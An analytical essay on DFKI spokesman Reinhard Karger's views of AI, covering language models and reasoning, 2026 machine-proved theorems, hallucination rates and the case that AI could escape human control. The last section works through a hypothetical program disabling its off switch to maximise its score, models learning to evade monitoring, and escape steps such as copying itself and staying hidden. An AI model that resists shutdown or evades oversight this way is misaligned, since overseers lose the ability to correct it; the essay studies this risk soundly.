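# Reinhard Karger's skepticism about AI extinction risk

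## Reinhard Karger, the 2023 warnings and the public record

Reinhard Karger is a German theoretical linguist and a long-serving spokesman of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In lectures and long newspaper essays, Karger treats AI as a powerful and sometimes astonishing tool that has no consciousness, will or aims. This view differs somewhat from that of the researchers and company heads who warn that AI could kill all humans, a possibility usually called extinction risk. (The wider term "existential risk" also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects.) The difference is easy to overstate, because Karger has written a good deal about what machines are but almost nothing about whether they could wipe out humanity. Readers have to infer Karger's view of extinction from remarks on other subjects.

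### Karger and DFKI

Karger studied theoretical linguistics and philosophy in Wuppertal, worked as an assistant at the chair of computational linguistics at Saarland University and joined DFKI in Saarbrücken in 1993, according to Medientage's conference biography, *Reinhard Karger*. Karger became DFKI's spokesman in 2011 and joined its supervisory board in May 2022. Karger's academic training shows in the essays, which draw on Kant, Hume and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas far more than on test results.

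It is a little unclear who speaks for DFKI today. One copy of a DFKI news item lists Karger as corporate spokesman, while another copy lists Andreas Schepers. A DFKI notice about the supervisory board calls Schepers "Co-Corporate Spokesman", which suggests that the two have shared the job. *The Brain is not the Benchmark — Humans are* (Karger, 2026) still lists Karger as company spokesman in its press contact, and DFKI does not seem to have announced a handover.

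DFKI's *Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert* describes the institute as a non-profit public-private partnership, founded in 1988, with sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and several other German cities. In lecture slides from April 2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz + Mensch*, Karger (2019) put the staff at 1,000 and described the business as project work without basic funding. DFKI (2022) estimated its financial volume for that year at €82.8 million, up from €56.6 million in 2019. Its size and name make it an obvious place for German editors to call with questions about AI, and answering them is the spokesman's job. Reporters were asking about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) long before ChatGPT. The IT weekly Computerwoche (2015) put the question to Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of DFKI. The institute also has a stake in the answer, because it depends on projects that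 promise useful AI. That gives its spokesman some reason to dismiss predictions of both miracles and catastrophe. Karger's arguments may still be sound, but they come from inside the German AI establishment.

### What the two letters asked for

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. Language models, on which chatbots are built, are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. The signatories called on all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least six months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, as quoted by Spies in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium*. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were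 to audit whether developers followed them. *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), a blog post by one of the signatories, quotes the letter's reason for the pause, an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict or reliably control".

Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and All About Industries also names two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Spies reported more than 1,400 signatories, TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) reported about 3,000 by 3 April, and the *Call for an AI moratorium* post reported 30,000 by 5 May.

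The Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, followed at the end of May with a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) counted some 350 signatories, including the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

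People often wrongly treat the two texts as one. The pause letter demanded a six-month halt because developers were, it argued, losing control of what they built. The extinction statement named the worst outcome but made no specific demand, which is partly why the heads of companies that the pause would have stopped could sign it. Someone might think a six-month halt foolish and still rank the risk of extinction with nuclear war, or favor the halt for reasons unrelated to extinction. A reaction to "the letters" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which letter, and which part of it, the person meant.

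Web searches found no comment by Karger on either text from March to June 2023. Two of his DFKI colleagues did comment, though not on his behalf. Rehm (2023), a researcher, called the pause letter "nothing but hype" in a message to a mailing list on 30 March. In June, DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, gave an interview that Saarland Informatics Campus announced under the headline *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023) ("Why AI will not wipe out humanity and why open source helps").

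### Hollywood and the homunculus, 2019

The earliest of Karger's texts to mention superintelligence is a set of slides from April 2019, whose title means "Artificial intelligence + human: unbeatable together!" The slides define AI as the digitization of human knowledge skills, a definition Karger repeats in nearly every later text. They then divide the field into "strong" and "weak" AI. Strong AI aims to create a comprehensive, humanlike artificial entity, ultimately with a machine consciousness. Karger calls it the homunculus, after the artificial little man of the alchemists. Weak AI focuses on particular abilities and on digital assistants that help people reach their own goals better, more easily or at a higher quality.

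Four labels accompany the two definitions: Hollywood, a market worth billions of euros, Singularity and Multiplicity. The singularity is the supposed moment when machines begin to improve themselves and surpass human intelligence. Multiplicity is a roboticist's alternative term, for mixed groups of people and machines that solve problems together. Karger almost certainly meant Hollywood and Singularity to go with the homunculus and the other two with the assistants. If so, the slide treats runaway superintelligence as a film plot and ties it to machine consciousness. Many who worry about extinction would reject that link, since their concern is what a system can do, whether or not it feels anything.

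The rest of the lecture is about smaller and nearer failures: image recognition that misses objects or sees ones that aren't there, and bias. Karger spends several slides on a March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and quotes at length from the American accident investigators' preliminary report. The car was traveling at 43 miles per hour when its sensors picked up the pedestrian, about six seconds before impact. The software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking for when the computer was driving and relied on the human operator to step in, but had not designed the system to alert the operator.

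Karger calculates that the car needed about 24 meters to stop and covered 28 meters in 1.3 seconds. The stopping distance comes from the German driving-school rule for emergency stops (a tenth of the speed in kilometers per hour, squared, then halved). The slide wrongly converts 43 miles per hour to 21.6 meters per second instead of about 19.2, but the corrected distance of 25 meters still leaves the car just enough room. The computer had identified the need to brake barely in time, but an engineering decision kept it from acting. The slides don't record what Karger said in the lecture, but the lethal machine they describe is an ordinary car with its brake switched off.

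### The afterword of 2020

A year later, in his afterword to the science fiction anthology *deep future*, Karger was more categorical. He explains that the stories stay below a "glass ceiling of knowledge": the writers may imagine anything that science allows in principle, but nothing that it appears to rule out. That excludes aliens, teleportation, time travel, the remote control of thoughts and conscious machines. Karger writes: "Machines cannot have consciousness. Full stop." He says they have no self, freedom, will, greed for power or goals of their own. In his view, they can simulate a great deal, but a simulation only imitates the world of persons and does not add a new person to it.

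Of all Karger's writing, this passage comes closest to the usual picture of AI doom, in which a machine comes to want power and takes it. Karger flatly denies that machines come to want power. In the afterword, this denial serves as a ground rule for storytellers, and Karger doesn't argue for it. Karger gave reasons later, in essays about language and human development.

Karger also raises concerns about AI in the same few pages, writing that AI tools may turn out "nightmarishly" as well as wonderfully capable. In one future Karger sketches, cameras cover all public space and software recognizes every face and action. Crime falls as promised, and citizens don't object, because they feel safer. Karger asks, "Will we lose the Enlightenment?" Karger also concedes that nobody can at present verify the behavior of neural networks, the pattern-learning programs behind most current AI, and that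 such systems often cannot show people the reasons for a result.

Karger closes with one of the principles AI researchers agreed on at the 2017 Asilomar conference. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts do not agree on them. Karger calls this practical wisdom. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter six years later, organized the conference. Principle 21 calls for planning for catastrophic and existential risks, but Karger doesn't quote it. Still, the afterword denies machines an inner life but declines to set a limit on what they may be able to do, so a reader who remembers only the "Full stop" will misunderstand Karger's position.

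### The newspaper essays, 2024 to 2026

Since the letters appeared, Karger has published a long essay each January in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), a leading German daily. The first appeared on 2 January 2024, seven months after the extinction statement, and would have been the natural place for a reply. *Machine Intelligence and Human Uniqueness* (Karger, 2024) mentions neither text and does not discuss extinction. The essay is about what separates people from machines, and Karger writes of the future in general that there may be worrying news "but the prospects are predominantly good".

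Two passages come near the subject. In one, Karger says that seeing machines as things without feeling has the welcome side benefit of freeing people from marketing promises, hubris and "visually stunning dystopia". Karger does not specify which dystopia. The wording suggests film, as the Hollywood label of 2019 did, but a reader in January 2024 could easily have taken it as a swipe at the previous spring's warnings.

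The other passage points the opposite way. Karger argues that because machines feel nothing, moral appeals cannot restrain them, so detailed rules must. Karger thinks it would be a mistake to give machines the freedom that German law gives people, who may do anything no law forbids, because machines differ so much from people in strength, endurance and speed. If people overlook those differences, "a singular optimization criterion" may lead to "a social disaster". The idea is that a system set to maximize one quantity will sacrifice whatever its makers forgot to protect. Researchers who fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, often start from the same idea. Karger stops well short of their conclusion. The disaster Karger describes is social, and Karger expects that rules, together with systems that can explain their results, can prevent it.

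In the next essay, *Chatbots are not conversation partners*, dated 6 January 2025, Karger (2025) questions the scaling hypothesis, the view that more data and computing power will keep improving AI until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, surpasses human intelligence. Karger accepts as "not controversial" that scale has driven the progress so far, but calls the extrapolation "problematic". The essay quotes an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which describes a field divided over whether scaling will be enough or new breakthroughs are necessary. This supports doubting the hypothesis but not rejecting it outright. Karger does not discuss what would happen if AGI did arrive. The "social danger" in this essay is that users take a chatbot's output for a real assertion. Karger calls the overall attitude "tool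 realism", which means judging AI by what it can and cannot do, without mistaking it for a mind or writing it off as a failure.

Karger's essay of 12 January 2026, at least in DFKI's English version, uses the words "existential risk" in an example about a fly. Karger writes that the fly dodges a hand because it correctly classifies the approaching hand as an existential risk, which shows that pattern recognition can be brilliant without any concepts behind it. The essay also says that people who trust a calculator when they work out a mortgage take "existential personal financial risks". Neither passage is about the survival of humanity. Karger's broad outlook is, if anything, less optimistic than two years before. The essay says it "remains unanswered" whether AI will bring "a socio-cultural downward spiral" or lasting growth for the common good.

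In 2026, Karger's concern is a misinformed electorate. He estimates that teaching every German voter to treat chatbot output critically would cost over €600 million, at ten euros for each of some 60 million people, with no certainty of success. He would rather Germany spent €600 million on research into AI whose answers are as dependable as a calculator's, with results in time for the 2029 federal election campaign. Karger makes this proposal as DFKI's spokesman as well as a linguist, and DFKI is the sort of place that might do such research.

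### From these statements to a view on extinction

Karger says in 2020 and again in 2024 that machines have no will and no goals of their own. Concluding from this that AI will not destroy humanity requires a further premise, that only something with goals of its own would turn on people. That premise appears in none of these texts, and the warning about a singular optimization criterion counts against it, because in that case a machine with no goals of its own does damage by pursuing what people set it to pursue.

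Karger's doubts about scaling also provide only the start of an argument against extinction risk. The full argument would be that bigger models will not reach AGI, that only AGI could threaten everyone, and that the danger is therefore remote. Karger's version of the first premise is too weak to support that conclusion, because AGI could arrive by another route, and in the same essays Karger hopes for exactly the kind of breakthrough that would make machines reason reliably. Calling Karger a skeptic about extinction is an inference. It is plausible given the tone of the remarks on Hollywood and dystopia, but Karger has not endorsed it. Karger's silence in spring 2023 does not help confirm it either, since a spokesman may stay out of a debate for many reasons, for example because the chief executive is giving the interview.

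If a short quotation from Karger turns up in a news report from those months, it will show that he used certain words on a certain day, but it will be limited evidence of his view. The report would probably not include the question he was asked, how much of his answer the reporter cut, or whether he was speaking for the institute. Most importantly, the quotation would be unlikely to include a probability or a time span, and "AI will not wipe us out" can mean that today's chatbots won't, that nothing will within decades, or that it is impossible in principle. Remarks by Karger's colleagues illustrate the problem. In the Computerwoche interview, Wahlster could see no problem of principle with a superintelligence building up "here", which refers to whichever complex software they had just been discussing. Rehm called a letter hype, but someone can think that without holding any view on the danger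 the letter describes. A reporter who quoted only "Machines cannot have consciousness. Full stop." from the 2020 afterword would have quoted Karger accurately but left out his advice, four pages later, not to assume that AI has a ceiling.

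## Karger's argument that language models do not reason

Karger's three January essays in the FAZ together make one argument, though none contains all of it. He argues that AI copies particular human abilities, and that today's neural networks copy pattern recognition. People can also reason, which for Karger means drawing conclusions from principles and answering to others for those conclusions. A chatbot can therefore produce a true sentence, but it cannot claim that the sentence is true. The argument is not about extinction, but it is the closest Karger comes to a theory of what AI can and cannot become, and the mathematics of 2026 has tested parts of it.

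### From patterns to reasons

Karger usually defines AI as the digitization of human knowledge skills. In the 2025 essay, Karger explains that having a skill means applying knowledge deliberately to reach a goal, and sometimes setting one goal aside for another. If AI copies human skills, judging the copy requires a description of the original, which is why Karger's essays about chatbots discuss infants, apes and eighteenth-century philosophers at such length.

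Karger's latest essay, *The Brain is not the Benchmark* (2026), uses Kant's division of human cognition into sensibility (which receives impressions), understanding (which sorts them under concepts), and reason (which draws conclusions from principles). Karger likens neural networks to the first two. A network that has processed millions of medical images can detect that a new scan resembles those with tumors, much as a radiologist learns through years of practice to spot a suspicious shadow. Language models process text in a similar way and also generate it, selecting words that are likely to fit. Karger argues that they lack reason because nothing in this process derives a conclusion from a principle.

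Karger compares a network to Kant's *Verstand*, translated as "understanding," which means the capacity to apply concepts. This is consistent with his later claim that language models have no understanding of content, because there he means that they don't grasp what their words are about.

The 2025 essay also discusses causality. Hume held that people learn about cause and effect from experience, while Kant held that the mind brings the concept to experience. Schopenhauer objected to both views, arguing that animals could not hunt or fight without an instinctive grasp of cause and effect. Karger concludes that this grasp is a mark of brains in general. Karger argues that a silicon chip is not an electronic brain, because it lacks this grasp, and not an electronic mind, because it cannot reason in language. Karger offers both claims as an example of tool realism.

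Karger's claim that silicon lacks causality is probably the weakest part of his argument. A single nerve cell has no grasp of cause and effect either, even though people do. Karger also allows that software can supply causality if its makers build in an explicit model of physical relationships, so we can infer little about any particular program from the silicon it runs on.

Karger takes from Habermas the idea of a "space of reasons", a practice in which anyone who states something can be asked for grounds and must supply them or back down. People learn this practice through other people. Karger relies on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who found that infants from about nine months begin to follow a parent's gaze to an object and to understand that both of them are attending to it. Children later learn to take another person's perspective and eventually to trade reasons in language.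 Karger argues that machines do not develop this way. In the 2024 essay, he adds that they have no feelings, intentions or point of view, so they can process a pointing gesture but cannot share attention with the person pointing.

### The same sentence from a doctor and from a chatbot

To see what Karger thinks is at stake, suppose a doctor looks at a scan and tells the patient, "This is a harmless cyst." The doctor has made an assertion. The patient may ask how the doctor knows, and the doctor can point to the thin, smooth wall and the fluid inside, or to the same shape on last year's scan. If those reasons turn out to be bad, the doctor has to take the statement back and may be liable for it.

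Now suppose a chatbot receives the same scan and produces the same five words. Karger considers them only output, which is "only possibly correct", even if they are true and the chatbot is right about cysts more often than the doctor. In Kant's terms, they are a problematic judgment (one that puts something forward as possible), whereas the doctor's judgment is assertoric (one that puts something forward as true). The patient hears the same sentence from both, but nobody vouches for the chatbot's. If the patient asks why, the chatbot will generate more text, perhaps about a thin wall and fluid, and the patient will take that for a reason. Karger objects that the chatbot has no access to reasons and doesn't intend its text as one.

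This difference is real but smaller than Karger suggests. Whether anyone vouches for a chatbot's output depends partly on law and contracts. A hospital or a developer could accept liability for it, and Karger argued in 2024 that ethical questions about AI are for developers, providers, users and regulators. He also describes diagnosis as trained pattern recognition, so an experienced radiologist may see a cyst first and look for reasons once the patient asks. The quality of the reasons is then what matters, and a second doctor can check it regardless of who or what produced them.

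### Scaling and the hybrid remedy

Karger bases his doubts that scaling will lead to AGI on the May 2024 interim report on AI safety, which left the question open. The report says that people who expect AI to need unpredictable breakthroughs "often think that recent progress hasn't overcome fundamental challenges like common sense reasoning". It also names flexible world models, which are internal models of how things behave that a system can adapt to new situations.

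In January 2025, Karger quoted both sides of that question from a report. A year later, when the report was 20 months old, he quoted only its doubters. That is weak evidence in a field that changes this quickly. The dispute continued in Germany in the meantime. Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) is the transcript of a press briefing on whether language models lead to general AI, where Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen, said that researchers were still debating what AGI means.

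Karger also picks a version of the scaling hypothesis that is easy to doubt, in which performance keeps growing in proportion to data and computing power. Belief in scaling does not require growth that fast. Even if each doubling of resources brought only a modest gain, machines could eventually overtake people, provided the gains continued and somebody kept paying for them. The achievements of 2026 do not settle whether the scaling hypothesis is right, because companies improve their training methods while enlarging their models.

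Karger's remedy is to combine a language model with symbolic AI (programs that apply explicit rules to symbols). The language model would split the user's request into tasks, symbolic AI would draw the conclusions and verify them, and the language model would then put the answer into words. The symbolic AI would use knowledge graphs, which store facts as labeled links between things, such as "Saarbrücken, capital of, Saarland".

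In the 2024 essay, Karger asks whether a chain of reasoning in such systems can combine claims that someone vouches for with claims that are merely probable, without ruining the conclusion. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, a chain of 20 steps has about a 36% chance of being right throughout, and a chain of 100 steps has less than a 1% chance. A pattern recognizer that is usually correct should therefore fail badly at long arguments, unless something catches its errors along the way.

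### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the natural place to test this, because a proof consists entirely of conclusions drawn from principles. Mathematicians can also catch errors with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms or earlier results, so a merely plausible sequence of words will be rejected.

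Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an 11-day run in which the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude had a route to follow because Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the result is better evidence of accuracy over a very long argument than of invention.

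The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November is a better test of invention, because no one had a proof to copy. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of the same products, except that half of the determinant's products have a minus sign. Those minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table with a number of operations that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

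Anthropic's model proved Valiant right. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the permanent needs at least about 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant c. With logarithms to base 2, n^k equals 2^(k·log n), and c·(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k·log n for any fixed k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, the same day. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

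张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. In the same article, Tom Gur of Cambridge comments that the result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had. Specialists had put much of their effort into a program based on algebraic geometry, but Fortnow notes that the Anthropic proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It ends with a diagonalization, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Claude could not have found the proof only by recognizing a resemblance to a known solution, because there was none.

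If reason is the ability to draw conclusions from principles, as Karger puts it, then these systems reason. Karger could reply that Lean is the sort of symbolic component the essays call for, which is partly right. The record supports Karger on the value of checking. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction by then, whereas several without one had. But in Karger's 2025 design, the symbolic system draws the inferences and the language model handles the wording, whereas in 2026 the language model found the inferences and the symbolic system checked them.

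Fortnow once expected something closer to Karger's design. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he quotes his 2022 article, where he observed that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and suggested combining it with symbolic tools. He hoped that AI might one day fill in the details of his informal proofs. He now writes that he "failed to imagine" that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

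Guessing blindly until something passes the checker would never produce a long valid proof, because the number of possible wrong ones is astronomical. The models surely do use a good deal of trial and error. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. But human mathematicians also try many things that fail, and anyone who had solved even a small fraction of those 372 problems would be famous.

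### How often models guess

Karger's complaint about output that is "only possibly correct" has more force outside mathematics, where software can check few answers. A proof checker such as Lean cannot verify a medical opinion or a claim about a party's pension policy.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer, to measure part of the problem. The firm scores accuracy separately from what it calls the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than admitting that it does not know, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Another of its articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort,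 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined, rather than as a share of all its answers. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. With a rate of 59%, it answers 236 of the other 400 wrongly and declines 164, so about 28% of the answers it gives are false. With a rate of 4%, it answers 16 wrongly and declines 384, so fewer than 3% of its answers are false. The 600 is hypothetical, and real models also differ in accuracy. The test is also harder than everyday use, since Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy.

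Even so, the results support Karger on an important point. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, yet when it lacks a fact, it still gives an answer more often than not. The user sees the same confident prose whether or not Astra has the fact. This is close to the "social danger" Karger described in 2025, that people mistake output for assertion, and Astra falls far short of the calculator he uses as the standard.

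Karger attributes unreliability to the fact that language models are probabilistic pattern recognizers, but this does not easily account for the differences between these four systems. All are built on language models, yet their guessing rates range from 4% to 59%. A model can also guess much less than another without being less capable. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points on its overall index and Claude Opus 5.5 59, although Opus guessed over four times as often. Differences in how the companies train their models presumably explain much of this variation. If so, developers can greatly reduce guessing without the new architecture Karger calls for, though a model that declines more questions is also less useful, and nobody has brought the rate to zero.

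### Ability and understanding

Karger's essays mix claims about what language models can do with claims about whether they understand anything. Results that refute a claim about ability may not affect a claim about understanding, which concerns what, if anything, lies behind the performance.

Several of Karger's claims about what language models can do are out of date. In January 2024, he called symbolic systems "still unbeaten" in logical reasoning, which may well have been correct then. In January 2025, he warned that users should not expect to gain new knowledge from current chatbots, which he said could teach only people who already knew the material. Both remarks were about the systems of the time, and neither describes those of late 2026. Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, recommends asking AI for help with a difficult step in a proof, which is the sort of teaching Karger ruled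 out.

Karger's statement in January 2026 that language models cannot reason conceptually is harder to interpret. The proof of VP ≠ VNP refutes it if he means that they cannot get from premises to a new conclusion by valid steps, but does not settle the question if he means that they take those steps without understanding the subject.

Karger's point about understanding makes no prediction. A chatbot might give excellent reasons every time, and he could still say that it did not intend them as reasons. This criticism is fairer than accusing him of a "shell game", Aaronson's (2026) term in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* for the way skeptics greet each new feat of AI by saying that no one ever denied it was possible. Falling back on understanding whenever a claim about ability fails would be a version of this, but Karger did not invent the point as an escape, since he was already stressing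 intentions and perspective in January 2024.

Understanding also has a more ordinary sense, which people can test. Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. His advisor, Michael Sipser, then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. So a person can follow every step of a proof without grasping the intuition behind it, and a Lean certificate guarantees only that the steps are valid. To test whether a model has that intuition, one could ask it Sipser's question. For VP ≠ VNP, one could also ask where the argument fails in a number system in which 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A good answer would be evidence of understanding in the sense that teachers care about, though it would not show that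 the model has intentions or a point of view.

Karger needs that richer sense to matter in practice, because in the 2024 essay he treats the differences between people and machines as a guide to the "upper limit" of what machines can achieve in principle. He applies this limit mainly to social intelligence, which he considers out of reach for machines. He thinks cognitive machine intelligence might succeed with the help of symbolic processing. In mathematics, systems that he thinks have no intentions or perspective have now done what the best human specialists could not. That is a good reason to distrust inferences about the limits of a machine's abilities that rest on its lack of an inner life. It is not much evidence about social intelligence, since many people who can prove theorems still misread social situations.

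## The case that AI could escape human control

Researchers who fear a loss of control can accept Karger's claim that chatbots lack reason and intention, because their argument is about what a system does in pursuit of a goal. AI may surpass people in the abilities that determine who is in control. Nobody knows how to give such a system a reliably safe goal, and a capable system with a wrong goal has an incentive to resist correction. People could therefore permanently lose control of it.

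### How a wrong goal could become permanent

Karl von Wendt, who wrote his doctoral thesis on AI in 1988 and publishes novels about its dangers under the name Karl Olsberg, has argued to German readers that AI could escape human control. He complained in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, an interview published by the technology-assessment researcher Reinhard Heil in March 2024, that hardly anyone in Germany took the existential risks seriously, although they were already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain.

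Von Wendt calls an AI uncontrollable if it makes decisions automatically and can counter or get around every measure people take to correct those decisions. He says it could lack some human skills, such as frying an egg, as long as it could plan and was much better than people at manipulating either humans or technical systems.

Von Wendt compares AI to a building contractor to explain why it is hard to give it a safe goal. The client has to explain exactly what the house should be like, the contractor may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and defects may not show for years. He thinks all three problems are worse with AI, which people understand less well than they understand contractors and cannot take to court. He also cites Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the pause letter, who warns that the machine may push whatever people forgot to mention to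 an extreme. Karger's warning about a singular optimization criterion is similar. Von Wendt gives carbon dioxide as an example of something people could not have mentioned, because nobody knew it mattered when industrialization began.

Training can also go wrong when the developers know exactly what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a program that takes actions on its own) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. The goals "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behavior throughout training, so no one could have told from the training record which of the two the agent was learning.

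Almost any goal gives an AI system that plans far enough ahead a reason to resist correction. The system cannot reach its goal if people switch it off or change that goal, so it has reason to prevent both and to gain influence that would help it do so. Researchers call these aims instrumental because they serve the main goal, whatever it is.

Von Wendt moves quickly from loss of control to extinction. He expects that the state of the world that best fits the machine's goal will very probably conflict with what people want, and often with their survival. He gives too little support for "often", since a machine could escape correction without needing anything that people depend on to live. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory of the pause letter, is more guarded. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he suggests that AI might eventually act in the physical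 world without needing people, and describes the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" of what could follow.

Von Wendt also thinks the danger could be near. In 2024 he gave humanity two decades at most and feared that the critical phase would begin before 2030. But the argument that AI could escape human control does not depend on this timeline or on scaling. Russell, like Karger, doubts that language models alone will lead to AGI, but he still warns of extinction.

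### Whether the danger requires a mind

Karger's essays count against this argument only if a dangerous machine would need reason, consciousness or intention. The usual reply is that a machine can be dangerous without these if it pursues a goal effectively. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as deception and evading oversight, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

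Suppose an insurer uses a program that draws up plans for processing claims, estimates how many claims each plan would complete in 30 days, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. It can process 100 claims a day. The staff intend to switch it off after ten days, so if it lets them, it will complete 1,000 claims. Another plan is to spend the first half day disabling the off switch. The program estimates an 80% chance that nobody will notice, in which case it will complete 2,950 claims in the remaining 29.5 days, and a 20% chance that the staff will stop it at once and it will complete none. The expected total for this plan is 0.8 × 2,950, or 2,360 claims, so the program disables the switch.

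The program can make this calculation without fearing death or wanting power. The switch would not work even if the program intended nothing in Karger's sense of the word.

The insurer might deduct 5,000 claims from the score whenever the staff catch the program tampering. With a 20% chance of getting caught, this penalty lowers the expected total from tampering by 1,000, to 1,360, which is still higher than the total from complying. Complying scores higher only if the chance of getting caught exceeds about 25%. The penalty also favors plans that are harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues report a similar effect in real training, where penalizing attempts to evade oversight can produce models that evade the monitoring instead.

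The example assumes a program that calculates the consequences of its own shutdown. Developers do not build chatbots that way, and von Wendt conceded in 2024 that GPT-4 and Gemini did not make long-term plans and follow them systematically. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can make a language model consistently behave like the claims program, since Karger's account of what reason is cannot settle the question.

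Karger thinks machines already have no goals of their own, but Bengio thinks engineers still have to work out how to build a capable one without them. As a remedy, Bengio founded LawZero in 2025, a nonprofit that is developing a system called Scientist AI. According to Fortune (2025), the system will estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and should serve as a guardrail for AI agents. In September 2026 Canada and Germany gave LawZero CAN$300 million, The Korea Times reported.

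### Failing at long plans

A skeptic could accept all this and still argue that unreliable machines will fail at long plans. To escape permanently, a system might have to obtain computing power, copy itself and stay hidden, and one mistake could expose the whole attempt. Karger has not made this argument, though his complaints about reliability would support it.

The evidence favored this answer when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February. The report said that agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In programming, agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour.

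That evidence has quickly become dated. The length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the same paper. At that rate, going from half an hour to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months. Yet only seven months later, Anthropic published Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The two measures are not directly comparable. Claude also had the help of Lean, a proof checker that caught its mistakes along the way, and no proof checker would do that for a plan to escape human control.

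However, an AI system can easily check whether some steps of such a plan have worked. If a stolen password doesn't open an account, the system can try another. It is much harder to tell whether an official is really persuaded or only pretending to be. Unreliability is therefore better protection against political scheming than against computer break-ins. The number of attempts also matters. A plan with a 1% chance of success has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. People can lower those odds by learning from the failures they notice.

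### Expert opinion and Germany's representative

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The 2026 edition found early signs of these capabilities, but not at a level that would enable a loss of control. It reports that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

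The January 2025 edition had reached a similar conclusion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes its finding of "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Opinions about whether this would happen within the next several years ranged from implausible to likely.

DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, represented Germany on that edition. In DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Krüger praises the report as a good survey of the risks but sees the greatest danger in faulty AI that becomes part of everyday life and gradually influences society. Loss of control appears in only one sentence of the press release, as a controversial point.

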